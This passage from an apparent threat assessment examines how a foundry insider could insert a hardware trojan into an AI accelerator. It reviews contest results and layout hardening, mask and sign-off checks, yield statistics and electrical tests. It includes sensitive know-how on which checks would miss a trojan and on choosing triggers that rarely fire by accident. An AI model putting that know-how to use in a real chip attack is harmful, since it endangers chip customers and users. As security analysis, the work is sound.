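The contest rules banned filler and spare cells for both attackers and defenders. This made the attack harder in one way, because an attacker on a real layout can delete fillers to make room. In the contest, attackers had to find empty sites or take space from working circuits. Their software took space by removing unneeded signal boosters and replacing oversized gates with smaller ones. Most layouts contain some unneeded boosters or oversized gates, even when nobody has added them as a defence.

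Removing large gaps was not enough to keep the attackers out of the CAST encryption core. The winning team, Team B, had left no gap of 20 or more sites, and the attackers' two less aggressive methods failed to insert a key-leaking trojan. Their most aggressive method, which also moved the customer's cells, inserted it without breaking a design rule. That version must still have missed a timing or electrical limit, because the attackers had no fully clean insertion against Team B during the contest.

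The aggressive method placed all 36 trojans in every team's layouts, but almost always with violations. The organisers did not let the attackers improve their methods during the contest. Afterwards, the attackers developed twelve automatic variants and tried them on the top three teams' layouts, which gave 108 combinations of trojan and defence. The table counts a combination as clean if the best attempt had no violations.

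| Defending team | Clean, contest methods | Clean, extended methods | Average design-rule violations, contest → extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 52 → 35 |
| B | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 21 → 8 |
| C | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 10 → 7 |
| All three | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 | |

The extended methods produced a clean result for one combination in six. Team B had won the contest, but its layouts were the easiest to attack cleanly. A defence that works against one set of methods may do much worse against the next, and a customer cannot change the layout after tape-out.

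The other 90 combinations all broke at least one design rule, and some also had timing problems. The attackers tried to repair some of these layouts by hand. They moved cells out of crowded spots, ran the ECO software again, and repeated this if new violations appeared. One layout needed three rounds. They concluded that a layout with more than about 30 design-rule violations, or one that missed its timing by many tens of picoseconds, was too hard to repair completely.

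On this basis, Knechtel and colleagues judged that an attacker could repair about 81% of the cases with design-rule violations and all of those with timing violations. Adding 81% of 90 to the 18 clean results gives about 91 of 108, or 84%. The paper's headline result is therefore partly an estimate, because the attackers did not produce 91 finished layouts. It also assumes someone with the skill and time to make the repairs. The automatic runs took tens of minutes each, but the paper gives no separate times for the manual work.

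The organisers also gave the attackers the timing limits and a list of the registers that held sensitive data, and the defenders had to keep those registers in the design. The contest therefore tested whether a trojan would fit next to a known target. A foundry employee would have to find the target first and estimate the timing limits from the layout.

The contest also used a non-commercial process kit, ASAP7, a free academic kit from Arizona State University and ARM that imitates a 7 nm process. The organisers removed some of its complex rules for vias so that more teams could take part, and added rules for metal layers that need more than one mask. The AES core ran at nearly 6 GHz in this process, far above the speed of a data-centre accelerator, which may mean that the kit's timing estimates are optimistic. Nobody manufactured the altered layouts.

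### What hardening costs

Layout hardening is a defense that tries to leave an attacker no usable room. TroLLoc fills the gaps with logic locking, so the added cells also make the circuit harder to understand. An attacker who removed them as if they were filler cells would break the circuit.

Its developers tested it on twelve small designs in a 45 nm process, with two types of locking gate. The share of occupied sites rose to between 94% and 99%, and the number of open sites fell by about 90%. Power use rose by an average of 18%. The average loss of speed was 0.5% or 1.4% of the clock period, depending on the type of gate. The locking keys were up to 2,746 bits long.

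They then tried to insert nine trojans from the 7 nm contest, adapted to the 45 nm process. On the unprotected layouts, six of the nine went in without any violations. One version of TroLLoc made seven of the nine harder to insert, including four that they rated impractical. The other version made eight harder, including six rated impractical. They rated an insertion impractical if it caused more than 25 design-rule violations or very large timing errors.

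These tests used the attackers' original contest methods. The extended methods raised the number of clean insertions on the contest layouts from one to 18, so TroLLoc might do less well against them. But the tests did not count the extra work that locking creates for an attacker. A trojan connected to a locked register could receive inverted data, and without the key the attacker would not know which bits to flip back.

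An 18% increase in power would be a lot for a whole accelerator, adding 126 watts to a chip that uses 700. The customer could instead protect only small blocks like the memory guard. If those blocks used 1% of the chip's power, an 18% increase in their power would add only 0.18% to the total. The attacker could still put the trigger outside a protected block, but would have to run at least one wire into it.

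Eslami and colleagues avoid most of the overhead by adding no cells. Their process first produces a compact layout in the normal way, then moves cells near the edges of each remaining gap towards its centre. It shifts them sideways if possible and otherwise moves them to another row. On the same twelve designs, this removed every gap of 20 or more sites and worsened a combined score for power, speed, area and routing quality by an average of 0.13%.

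The process also removed all the large gaps from a design of 360,000 cells, made up of 64 copies of a small processor, with no increase in cell area and almost none in power. In the paper's comparison, another hardening method raised total power by 2–14%, and a third raised it by as much as 18% and failed to meet the timing requirements.

The low overhead makes this method attractive, but Eslami and colleagues did not try to insert any trojans. Their threshold of 20 sites matches the size of the A2 trojan, but a trojan can be spread over smaller gaps. Team B's CAST layout also had no gap that large, yet the attackers used ECO software to make room in it. Removing large gaps probably makes an attacker's work slower and less reliable, but there is no evidence that it would keep a trojan out.

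Knechtel and colleagues say that commercial design software and industrial practice do not yet include this kind of hardening. A foundry is therefore more likely to receive a layout made compact for cost and speed than one deliberately protected.

### What carries over to 3–5 nm

None of these experiments used a commercial process at 3–5 nm, so any conclusion about a current accelerator is an extrapolation. The evidence on space carries over best. The largest contest trojan has 46 cells. Assuming ten transistors per cell, it would cover about 5 square micrometres at the H100's average density. A 50-micrometre square around the memory guard has an area of 2,500 square micrometres. Even if cells and memory filled 95% of it, 125 square micrometres would remain, about 25 times the trojan's area.

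That space would be in many small pieces, and the attacker would have to connect them. The total empty space on an 800 mm² chip helps him much less, because a gap on the other side of the die is too far from the guard. A large chip mainly gives him more targets to choose from, so if one suitable control circuit sits in a crowded area, another may have room around it.

Design rules are a greater obstacle. They caused most of the remaining problems in the 7 nm contest, even though the organisers had simplified some of them. A 3 nm process has thousands of complex rules, and the fine wires near the transistors leave little room to add more wires. Automatic attempts could well succeed less than one time in six on an equally dense layout. They could succeed much more often on a less dense layout with fillers to remove, as the 65 nm cores and the unprotected 45 nm designs suggest.

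The foundry has an advantage here because it wrote the rules and can check a changed layout against them. Designers also use ECOs to make late corrections to chips in these processes, so ECO software has to handle the same rules. An experienced layout team working for the foundry could repair the remaining violations by hand, as the contest attackers did.

Timing is less certain because the attacker does not have the customer's timing constraints. Perez and Pagliarini estimate the clock speed from the slowest path in the extracted circuit. As they acknowledge, this estimate can be wrong, because designers allow some signals two or more clock periods to arrive. If such a path took 1,200 ps, the attacker could estimate a clock period of 1,200 ps when the real one was 667 ps, and he would think he had far more slack than he did. The published speed of an earlier product would help him correct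 the estimate, but an accelerator has many clocks, and the speed of the one for a small control block may not be public.

The attacker can reduce the risk by choosing a path that looks fast even under cautious assumptions. Control circuits like the memory guard often have only a few gates between registers, so they have more slack than a multiplier. In the worked example, carrying *locked* across the block took most of the 645 ps. If its register had been next to the guard, the same trojan would have easily fitted in the available time.

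An accelerator is so large that the attacker is unlikely to load the whole chip into layout software for a 46-cell change. If the file keeps its hierarchy, he can take out one block and edit it, which avoids part of the cutting and merging that Perez and Pagliarini considered risky. With flattened data, he would have to cut out a region himself and make sure every shape along its edge still matched when he put it back.

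Room and timing are therefore unlikely to prevent the foundry as a whole from making a small addition near a known target. A lone employee is less likely to succeed, because he may not have time for several rounds of manual repair. He could practise on other layouts for months beforehand, though, because every customer's chip in a given process has to follow the same design rules and most use the same few cell libraries. Knechtel and colleagues have also published their trojans and insertion software. Once the real layout arrived, he would still have to find the target, insert the trojan and fix any violations before mask-making began.

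## Masks, schedule and yield

For several weeks after tape-out, the foundry processes the layout file and makes masks from it. An attacker inside the foundry who has altered the layout has to keep colleagues and the customer from noticing the change during this work.

The trojans that researchers have built in silicon did not have to pass this test. Perez and Pagliarini designed their chip in November 2020 and a partner foundry made it in March 2021, but the layout they sent already contained the trojans. The foundry received that layout as the customer's own and had no clean version to compare it with. The same is true of the A2 chips. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that rogue engineers could insert a trojan without disturbing a tightly scheduled and rigorously checked process.

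### From the layout file to the wafer

*System and method for customized tape-out requests for integrated circuit manufacturing* (Tsao, Feng and Tseng, 2005), a TSMC patent application, describes software for the order that starts a tape-out. The software takes the customer's initial information and loads a template for the masks. An unexpected extra mask would probably stand out against this template, but different shapes on an expected mask would not.

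Customers commonly send the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's entire contents. If the foundry calculates a different number, the file changed on the way. This would reveal tampering by an outsider who intercepted the layout, unless he could replace the checksum too. The checksum gives little protection once the file arrives, because the foundry's own processing changes the contents and the original number no longer matches.

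The foundry then checks the layout against its design rules and inserts any blocks that it supplied itself. It may also add fill, small unconnected pieces of metal and other material placed in sparse areas. Fill spreads the material evenly so that the factory can polish the wafer flat between layers. Many customers add the fill before tape-out because it slightly slows nearby wires. If the foundry adds it, the mask data will contain many shapes that are not in the customer's file.

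Some layers have lines too fine to print in one exposure, so software splits them between two or more masks. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength than the light from older sources, so fewer layers need splitting. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV for up to 14 layers, and its 3 nm process uses it for more.

The image printed from a mask is still blurred, so optical correction distorts the shapes on the mask to bring the printed image close to the intended one. TSMC's *Mask Services* describes how the company converts customers' layout data with correction models fitted to its own process. The software simulates the printed image and compares it with the layout it received. If that layout contains a trojan, the software corrects the trojan's shapes the same way as the rest. An attacker who waited until after this step would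 have to correct his own shapes on every mask he changed, so he has a strong reason to act earlier.

The result still has to make a valid mask. *Cycle time reduction by Html report in mask checking flow* (Russell, Lu and colleagues, 2017) describes a check that assembles the whole mask from its components and looks at each one for misplacement or damage. The check does not involve the customer's netlist.

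Electron beams then write the pattern onto a blank plate, and a machine inspects the finished mask. When a mask holds several copies of a small chip, the inspection machine can compare the copies with each other. A die as large as the H100 nearly fills the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so the mask holds only one copy, and the inspection machine has to compare it with the data used to write it. That comparison would reveal a change made only to the mask, but not a change made to the data.

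Mask inspection is improving. *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) reports that the industry experts surveyed expected the share of EUV masks inspected with EUV light to rise from 30% in 2023 to 63% in 2026. Inspecting a mask with the light that will print it makes it easier to find the defects that matter. However, a mask made from altered data would still pass inspection, because it would match that data.

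Wafer inspection has a similar limitation. It usually compares neighbouring dies, and dies printed from the same masks all contain the same trojan.

### Whether the customer would see the final data

The customer is the only party with an independent copy of the design, so its best chance to find a change is to examine the mask data before the foundry writes the masks. TSMC (2000) introduced a service for this called eJobview, which displayed the data in a web browser. Until then, some customers had flown to Taiwan or California to look at it. TSMC offered the service to designers who required this step, so the examination was evidently optional.

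Other companies offer something similar today. USJC, a Japanese foundry, lists mask data sign-off as a function of its customer portal. In *Verifying Your Data*, the mask maker Compugraphics encourages customers to approve the final data before manufacture and offers to return it as an OASIS file. No public source confirms whether NVIDIA approves the final mask data for its accelerators.

A reviewer looking at the data on a screen can check the orientation of the chip and a few selected places, but only software can compare everything. If each view covered a square of 10 by 10 micrometres, one layer of the H100 would need 8.1 million views, which would take 94 days without a break at one view a second.

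Optical correction makes that comparison harder. Electronic Design's *GPU Software Brings New Level of Speed to Fab Chip Design* (2023) notes that modern masks rarely resemble the finished chip. They also contain assist features, small extra shapes that improve how neighbouring shapes print but do not print themselves. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations*, one panellist recalls that assist features became an industry standard within a few years. A customer could still search for mask shapes far from anything in its own layout, but it would have to allow for the splitting, the fill and the assist features.

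It would be simpler for the foundry to return the data after merging and fill but before optical correction. The customer could then compare all the shapes except the fill and the foundry's blocks directly with its own file. This would probably expose a lone employee who had altered the layout before that point. But if the foundry itself were behind the change, it could return a clean file and make the masks from a different one.

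| Step | Reference for the comparison | Who holds the reference | Would an earlier change to the layout show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of the file | Checksum | Customer and foundry | Yes, if it happened on the way |
| Design-rule check | Process rules | Foundry and customer | Only if it breaks a rule |
| Optical correction | Layout as it stands at that point | Foundry | No |
| Mask-data check | Mask rules and plan of the mask | Foundry | Only if it breaks a rule |
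| Customer sign-off | Customer's own layout | Customer | Yes, if software compares the shapes |
| Mask inspection | Mask data | Foundry | No |
| Wafer inspection | Neighbouring dies | Foundry | No |

### How many masks, how much money and how long

The H100 needs 89 masks, according to NVIDIA figures reported by Electronic Design. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of a mask set at more than $10 million for a 7 nm process and expected 3 nm sets to reach the $40 million range. A $40 million set of 89 masks would average about $450,000 per mask. EUV masks cost more than the average. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, the lithography expert Levinson describes a huge difference in price between optical and EUV masks over their lifetime.

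NVIDIA says optical correction takes up to two weeks per mask on ordinary processors and eight hours with its own GPUs and software. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so these figures are partly advertising. Correcting 89 masks one after another would take about a month at the faster speed and more than three years at the slower one, so foundries work on many masks at once. NVIDIA writes that the faster software speeds up every mask in the factory, which would also leave an attacker less time to alter the layout.

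Making the mask takes additional time. A 2019 industry survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering found an average turnaround of 11 days for masks in the 7–11 nm range. Masks for 3–5 nm are more complex, so two weeks or more is a reasonable guess.

The factory uses the transistor masks first and the masks for the top wiring last, so it doesn't need them all at once. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days of factory time per mask, or three to four and a half months for 89 masks. If a trojan needs new transistors, the attacker has to change the data before the foundry writes the first masks. If the change affects only the upper wiring, the attacker may have weeks longer.

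### Changes before and after the masks exist

A change made before the masks exist adds almost nothing to the cost, because the foundry has to write the whole set anyway. In the 65 nm experiment, ECO software inserted trojans within minutes. Perez and Pagliarini place the attack in the period when a foundry employee prepares the layout for manufacture, which they expect to be short because foundries usually work at full capacity. They also assume that one employee can carry out the attack, but they give no evidence about who can open a customer's file, who can replace it, or what records the foundry keeps.

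An attacker who changes the design after the masks are made must replace every mask the change affects. At $450,000 per mask, an additive trojan that affected 30 masks would require about $13.5 million in replacements, and a change to five wiring masks would require about $2.3 million. A foundry or a state could pay this, but a lone employee could not quietly order the new masks, withdraw the old ones and book the expense. The factory would also have to start new wafers or use those that had not yet reached the first altered layer.

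Foundries sometimes replace worn or damaged masks, and TSMC regularly checks its masks for scratches, particles and ageing. If someone had altered the stored mask data, the replacement would include the change. But foundries normally replace one mask at a time, so this would work only for a change confined to one layer. TSMC also links mask services across its factories through a common computer system. If TSMC used several copies of the mask, the altered copy would not match the others.

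### The Blackwell mask change

On 28 August 2024, NVIDIA told investors that it had changed the mask for its Blackwell GPU to improve production yield, a rare public example of such a change to a leading-edge accelerator. It had shipped samples to customers in the quarter that ended on 28 July, and planned to start ramping up production in its fourth quarter, from late October to January. It had also set aside money for low-yielding Blackwell material.

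Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that the change did not require altering the chip's function (Fortune, 2024). In October he said that the design worked but had a flaw that lowered the yield, and that this was "100% NVIDIA's fault" (HotHardware, *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*).

NVIDIA did not identify the masks. SemiAnalysis reported a rumour that engineers had redesigned the top few wiring layers and the bumps that connect the die to its package. TrendForce cited industry sources who also blamed the metal layers and said no new tape-out was necessary. They presumably meant a complete tape-out, since changing a mask requires new data for at least that mask. If the change affected only the upper wiring, the factory could have used wafers whose transistors were already finished, saving much of the usual production time.

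Exactly how long the fix took is also unclear, because NVIDIA did not say when it learned of the flaw or ordered the new mask. TrendForce's sources said the problem was solved by July. In August the press expected a delay of three months or more. In November NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, described the mask change as complete and successful, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4*. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia feeds Wall Street's craving for Blackwell numbers* reported that NVIDIA had by then delivered 13,000 samples and was in full production. If production shipments kept to the planned quarter, they came roughly two to five months after the August statement.

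Even a fix that did not change the chip's function involved the chief executive, investors and the press. A foundry could more easily replace masks secretly during a revision the customer had requested, because everyone would expect new masks and data.

### Why a revision can remove the trojan

The customer makes each revision from its own files, which do not contain the trojan. If it sends a completely new layout, the foundry makes a new set of masks, and the attacker has to insert the trojan again. The target may have moved, and the gaps he used may be gone.

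The customer often changes only some wiring layers to save time and money. The trojan's transistors then remain on the old masks, but the new masks lack any wires it had on the replaced layers. The trojan may stop working or, worse for the attacker, a new wire may cross its remaining metal and cause a short circuit. The repair may also fail because it relies on a spare cell that the attacker removed, and the customer's files would not show why.

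A trojan can survive a revision if all its wires lie in layers that the customer leaves unchanged. For example, the rumoured Blackwell change to the top few metal layers might not have disturbed a small trojan wired near the transistors.

An attacker who wants to wait for the final version may not know which revision will go into mass production. If he alters only the last revision, the customer will have clean chips from earlier ones to compare with it, while a trojan added only to the first may be gone before the product goes on sale. A foundry can assign the same people to every revision, but a lone employee may be moved to another customer's project between revisions.

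### What the trojan does to the yield

Particles and small process errors leave random defects on every wafer. If *A* is the area of a die and *D* the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, each die has *A* × *D* such defects on average. If the defects fall independently, the chance that a die has none is

Y = exp(−A·D)

An H100 die has an area of 8.14 cm². At an assumed 0.1 defects per cm², each die has an average of 0.814 defects, and the yield is exp(−0.814), or about 44%. Of the sixty or so dies on a wafer, about 27 would have no fatal defect. NVIDIA can sell more than 27 because it can switch off some defective SMs.

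A trojan covering 100 µm² would be about twenty times the estimated area of the largest trojan in the 7 nm contest. It would occupy one millionth of a square centimetre, raise the average number of defects per die by 0.0000001, and lower the yield by one part in ten million. Across the six million dies from 100,000 wafers, the expected loss would be about a quarter of one good die. Chance alone changes the number of good dies by about four from one wafer to the next, so nobody could see the trojan's effect in the yield figures. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the trojan sits in an existing gap and does not make the die larger.

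The calculation assumes that defects are random, but the main risk to the attacker is a systematic fault, which appears in the same place on many dies. The attacker could cause one by squeezing a connection into a crowded spot where it often fails to print properly, or by leaving a path with too little timing slack.

For example, a fault that broke the memory guard in 5% of otherwise good dies would reduce the yield from about 44% to 42%. This loss of just over one die per wafer might look like normal variation at first. But 100 wafers contain about 6,000 dies, and if the fault were independent of other defects, about 300 dies would have it at the same location. At the assumed defect density, the expected number of random defects in a given 100 µm² patch across all 6,000 dies is only 0.0006.

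Yield engineers at the foundry and the customer look for this kind of pattern. They map failures across wafers and dies, and scan data can help them narrow a failure down to a few wires. They may then cut into a failed chip at that point and examine it under a microscope. If the chip has a gate where their copy of the layout shows a filler cell, they have found the trojan during a routine search for a manufacturing problem.

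This happens only if the fault affects the original circuit. If a connection fails inside the trojan without disturbing the circuitry around it, the chip passes its normal tests but the trojan doesn't work. The attacker can therefore accept some failures in the cells he adds, but very few in the wires he connects them to.

Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC found the Blackwell flaw, though only late in production. So honest foundry staff have a reason to investigate a customer's design when too many chips fail. But the Blackwell flaw was costly enough for NVIDIA to report it to investors, and a well-made trojan would not give anyone the same reason to investigate.

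TSMC also gives customers online access to data on pilot lots, wafer yields and acceptance tests, and updates each lot's status three times a day. Acceptance tests normally measure special test structures between the dies. They could reveal a change in doping across the whole wafer, because the test transistors would change too, but they would not reveal gates added inside a die.

### People and records

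Neither TSMC nor NVIDIA publishes how many people handle a tape-out. The work described above involves at least four groups at the foundry: one receives the file, one prepares the mask data, one makes the masks and one studies the yield. The customer has its own layout and yield engineers.

A lone employee does not have to deceive each of these people, because most of them compare their work with data he has already altered and would process the trojan without knowing it. Records are a bigger problem for him, because the foundry probably keeps the original file and its computers may log who opened or replaced it. If anyone later compares the original with the file used for the masks, the difference will be obvious, and the log may identify him.

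| Obstacle | Lone employee | Foundry as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the layout | Needs to work on that product or break in | Can grant it |
| Original file and access logs | Has to alter them or hope nobody checks | Can keep a second, secret set |
| Design-rule and mask-data checks | Has to pass them | Can waive a violation, if the chip still works |
| Customer sign-off | Risks exposure if the customer compares shapes | Can show the customer clean data |
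| Replacement masks | Cannot easily order them | Can order and pay for them |
| Investigation of low yield | Has to rely on luck | Can direct its own engineers elsewhere |
| Customer's layout and finished chips | Has no control | Has no control |

At some foundries, another company would also handle the data. UMC, a Taiwanese competitor of TSMC, buys its masks from outside suppliers, while TSMC makes masks itself. With an outside mask maker, more people handle the data and there are more records, but there is little added protection against a changed layout, because the mask maker checks its masks against the data the foundry sent.

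A foundry acting as a whole would not need to tell its entire staff, because a small group with authority over the files could prepare the change while everyone else worked normally. But each person who knows might talk. If each had an independent 1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, the chance of exposure within five years would be about 5% for one employee, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The 1% is only an assumption, but it illustrates how bringing in more people makes the secret harder to keep, even though it gives the foundry control over more of the checks.

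## What the customer's electrical tests could reveal

The customer could next notice a change when engineers switch on the finished chips. They test every chip for manufacturing defects and spend months trying out the first ones to find design mistakes. These tests could expose a trojan that disturbs the chip's normal behaviour, even though they aren't meant to find trojans.

### Scan testing the memory guard

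A scan test checks whether the logic on a chip behaves like the logic in the customer's netlist. Software calculates the test patterns and expected results from that netlist, so they match the original design even if someone at the foundry has altered the layout.

The simplest patterns are designed to detect a defect that leaves one wire stuck at 0 or 1. The memory guard has four wires: *request*, the inverter's output, *locked* and the NOR gate's output, so there are eight possible faults. If *locked* is stuck at 0, for example, a pattern can reveal the fault only by setting both *locked* and *request* to 1. The request is needed because without one the guard refuses access whatever the value of *locked*. Given this pattern, a faulty guard would output 1 instead of 0.

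Three patterns, applied through the scan chain, are enough to detect all eight faults.

| *request* | *locked* | Correct *grant* | Faults the pattern detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *request* stuck at 0, inverter output at 1, *locked* at 1, NOR output at 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *request* stuck at 1, inverter output at 0, NOR output at 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *locked* stuck at 0, NOR output at 1 |

Fault coverage is the share of these assumed faults that the patterns detect. It is 100% for the guard and somewhat lower for large designs. In a block with 10 million possible faults, 99% coverage would leave 100,000 undetected.

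The same patterns would expose many cell swaps. If an attacker replaced the NOR gate with a cell that ignores *locked*, the guard would grant the request in the third pattern and the chip would fail the test. Every chip from the same masks would fail in the same place, so engineers would soon investigate.

Replacing the NOR gate with an XNOR gate is harder to catch, because the altered guard's output is wrong only when there is no request and the memory is locked. None of the three patterns uses that combination, so the altered guard would pass a test with 100% coverage. In practice, the altered guard would probably still fail, because testing the rest of the chip takes many patterns, and the software usually fills the bits it doesn't need with random values. Each random pattern has a one in four chance of containing the missing combination, so the chance that 20 patterns all miss it is about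 0.3%.

Manufacturers often find real defects by this kind of luck. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, calls the stuck-wire model grossly inaccurate. Newer models cover slow signals and defects inside cells, but the paper cites an estimate that, for one class of defects, over 90% of detections are not explained by the values the models require.

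A swap is therefore risky for the attacker unless the surrounding circuit makes it very hard to produce the combination of inputs that would reveal it. Dorschel and colleagues, who studied swaps between cells that look alike, assume that their best examples would be hard to find with electrical tests, but they did not examine this.

### Logic that stays idle

Suppose the attacker instead adds a gate that forces *grant* to 1 when a trigger fires, and otherwise passes on the NOR gate's output unchanged. While the trigger is idle, the guard gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs. The calculated coverage is still 100%, because the software counts only faults in the customer's netlist, which does not contain the trojan. Knechtel and colleagues say more generally that tests designed to find defects do not help find an added function that rarely activates.

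A scan test could still set off a trigger by accident. The tester can load registers with combinations that never occur in normal use, and one of these might activate a trojan. Shifting values through the scan chains also makes many wires switch much more often than usual, which might charge the capacitor in an analogue trigger like A2. If the payload then changed a value that the tester reads out, the chip would fail the test. Knechtel and colleagues concede that testing might expose the trojans from their contest, because those trojans target the registers that hold sensitive data.

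Researchers have also designed patterns to produce rare combinations. *ATTRITION* (2022) lists claimed detection rates of 79% to 96% for four such methods, but warns that inadequate evaluation can create a false sense of security. The methods also need many patterns, which lengthens the test.

The table sorts the main kinds of change by their likely effect on a routine scan test.

| Change | Likely result of a scan test | What else might expose it |
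|---|---|---|
| Swap or cut that alters tested logic | Fails on every chip | Ordinary use of the function |
| Swap that matters only for a rare combination | Passes if no pattern contains the combination | Random test programs |
| Added digital logic with a rare trigger | Passes | Accidental firing |
| Analogue trigger | Passes, unless shifting sets it off | Programs that make the wire switch rapidly |
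| Doping change in a block without scan chains | Not tested | The block's self-test, if the attacker has not allowed for it |
| Adder inputs connected in a different order | Passes, because the sum is the same | Long reliability trials |
| Extra load on a signal path | Passes if the signal still arrives in time | Precise delay measurements |

### Memory tests and self-tests

Scan chains do not reach every bit of a large memory, so designers add a small circuit that tests the memory from inside the chip. In a common method, the circuit first writes 0 to every address. It then goes through them again, checking each for a 0 and writing a 1, and makes further passes in both directions. If this takes ten operations per address and each address holds 32 bytes, the 60 MB second-level cache on the H100's full die needs about 19 million operations, which take about 13 milliseconds at 1.5 billion operations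 a second.

These tests are good at finding damaged bits and faulty addressing. They would probably detect it if an attacker had disconnected part of the memory, but they do not check who may read the memory. A built-in test normally bypasses circuits like the memory guard.

Other blocks test their logic by compressing many results into a short checksum. A random error has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the correct 32-bit checksum, but an attacker can search for a change that does, as Becker and colleagues did with the random-number generator. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) addresses this weakness.

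### Post-silicon validation

When the first chips arrive, the customer's engineers load the firmware, run increasingly demanding programs and vary the voltage, clock speed and temperature. They are mainly looking for design mistakes that simulation missed. They can easily check a matrix multiplication, for example, by repeating it on another processor. They can also confirm that the chip refuses access to locked memory.

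Comparing the chip's internal state with a simulation would reveal more, but simulating a whole accelerator is extremely slow. A detailed simulator running at 1,000 clock ticks a second would need about 17 days to reproduce one second of work on a chip running at 1.5 billion ticks a second. Mitra and colleagues consider such comparisons nearly impossible for all but the shortest whole-system tests. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulating faults in the gates of a modern, production-class GPU design while it ran small test programs. This took over three million simulator hours, or more than 340 years on a single simulator.

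In practice, engineers mostly compare final results, which a dormant trojan does not change. If a trojan did activate during validation, engineers would still have to find the cause. Mitra and colleagues report that billions of clock cycles can pass between a hardware error and its first visible sign, such as a crash. Many errors are also hard to reproduce because the timing of other events varies between runs.

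### The chance of an accidental firing

The attacker wants a trigger that never fires during testing. Suppose the trojan waits for one particular 64-bit value to appear on a bus and checks the bus 2 billion times a second. If every value is equally likely, each check has one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, of setting it off. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the expected number of accidental firings on one chip is

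(2 × 10⁹) × (3.16 × 10⁷) ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0034

The chance of at least one firing in a year is therefore about 0.3% for a single chip, but large AI companies use many thousands of chips.

| Use | Expected accidental firings |
|---|---|
| Five minutes of factory testing on each of 100,000 chips | 0.003 |
| Six months of validation on 100 chips | 0.17 |
| One year of service on 100,000 chips | About 340 |

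Factory testing would almost certainly miss this trojan. The validation team would have about a 16% chance of triggering it if its chips ran constantly. Once the product was in wide use, it would trigger somewhere in the world almost every day.

If every streaming multiprocessor (SM) had a trigger checking that SM's own data, an H100 with 132 working SMs would have about 0.45 accidental firings a year, and 100,000 chips would have about 45,000. Each additional bit in the trigger value would halve the rate, but a longer value would be harder to deliver to the chip intact.

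Neural networks produce many zeros and repeated values, so some 64-bit values are common and others may never appear. A trigger set to a common value could fire on the first day of validation. The attacker would struggle to estimate how often a value will appear on a chip whose software does not exist yet.

The payload would determine what the customer noticed. Opening the memory guard for one tick would probably have no visible effect, because no program would be trying to read the locked memory at that moment. Shutting the chip down would cause a crash that someone would record.

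### Burn-in and reliability trials

In burn-in, the manufacturer runs chips at high temperature and voltage so that weak ones fail before sale. The customer may also test a sample for much longer to estimate the product's lifetime. A common formula for how much faster chips fail when hot is

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where *E* is an energy that depends on the type of failure, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. For an assumed energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 70 °C would age about 26 times as fast at 125 °C. A trial of 1,000 hours would then represent about three years of use.

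Such a trial might expose the adder attack of Heidary and Joardar, which slows a multiplier over several years. Engineers would have to run realistic data through the multipliers and measure the chip's top speed before and after. They might still miss the attack, because heat speeds up some kinds of wear much less than the formula gives for this energy. Ordinary burn-in is far too short to reveal the attack, and it does not catch all accidental weaknesses. Mitra and colleagues found that 29% of the faulty chips Google sent back for analysis had passed the vendor's tests when new and later failed them.

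### Faulty chips and fleet tests

Data centres already contain many faulty chips that passed every factory test. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million compute chips in Google's data centres are defective in this way, while the industry expects 100 to 500. They found similar rates across all types of compute chip. Factory tests miss these faults partly because manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than a few minutes.

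About one chip in 1,000 causes silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices. Google's engineers added detailed checks to thousands of AI training runs. Accelerators already known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours.

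Google and Meta therefore keep testing chips after they enter service. On one Google server platform, tests in the last few days before use found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29%, engineers found 49% by following up signs of trouble such as repeated crashes, and checks built into important software found the last 10%. Meta uses Fleetscanner to test its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and Ripple to run very short tests alongside normal work. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious patterns in software errors and outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

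These methods are less effective against trojans because they mostly look for a chip that behaves differently from the others. Google, for example, suspects a processor if at least 80% of a machine's system crashes happen on one of its cores. A trojan in the masks is present in every chip, so no chip stands out.

Meta describes repeating some training steps on other machines and stopping if the results differ. This would not catch a trojan that responds only to the data, because every chip with that trojan would make the same mistake. If the trigger also depended on something that varied between chips, such as how long each had been running, the results would differ and could expose the trojan. Meta can also record the normal range of each neuron's output and look for values outside it. This might detect the unusually high values that HAMLOCK's altered neurons produce, although Meta calls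 the method costly and suggests checking only a sample of the data.

Ordinary faults also help hide accidental firings. At Google's rate, about 500 of 100,000 accelerators would be defective, and defective chips tend to fail repeatedly. But the 340 or so accidental firings in a year would nearly all happen on different chips, with fewer than one chip on average having two, and each affected chip would work normally after a restart.

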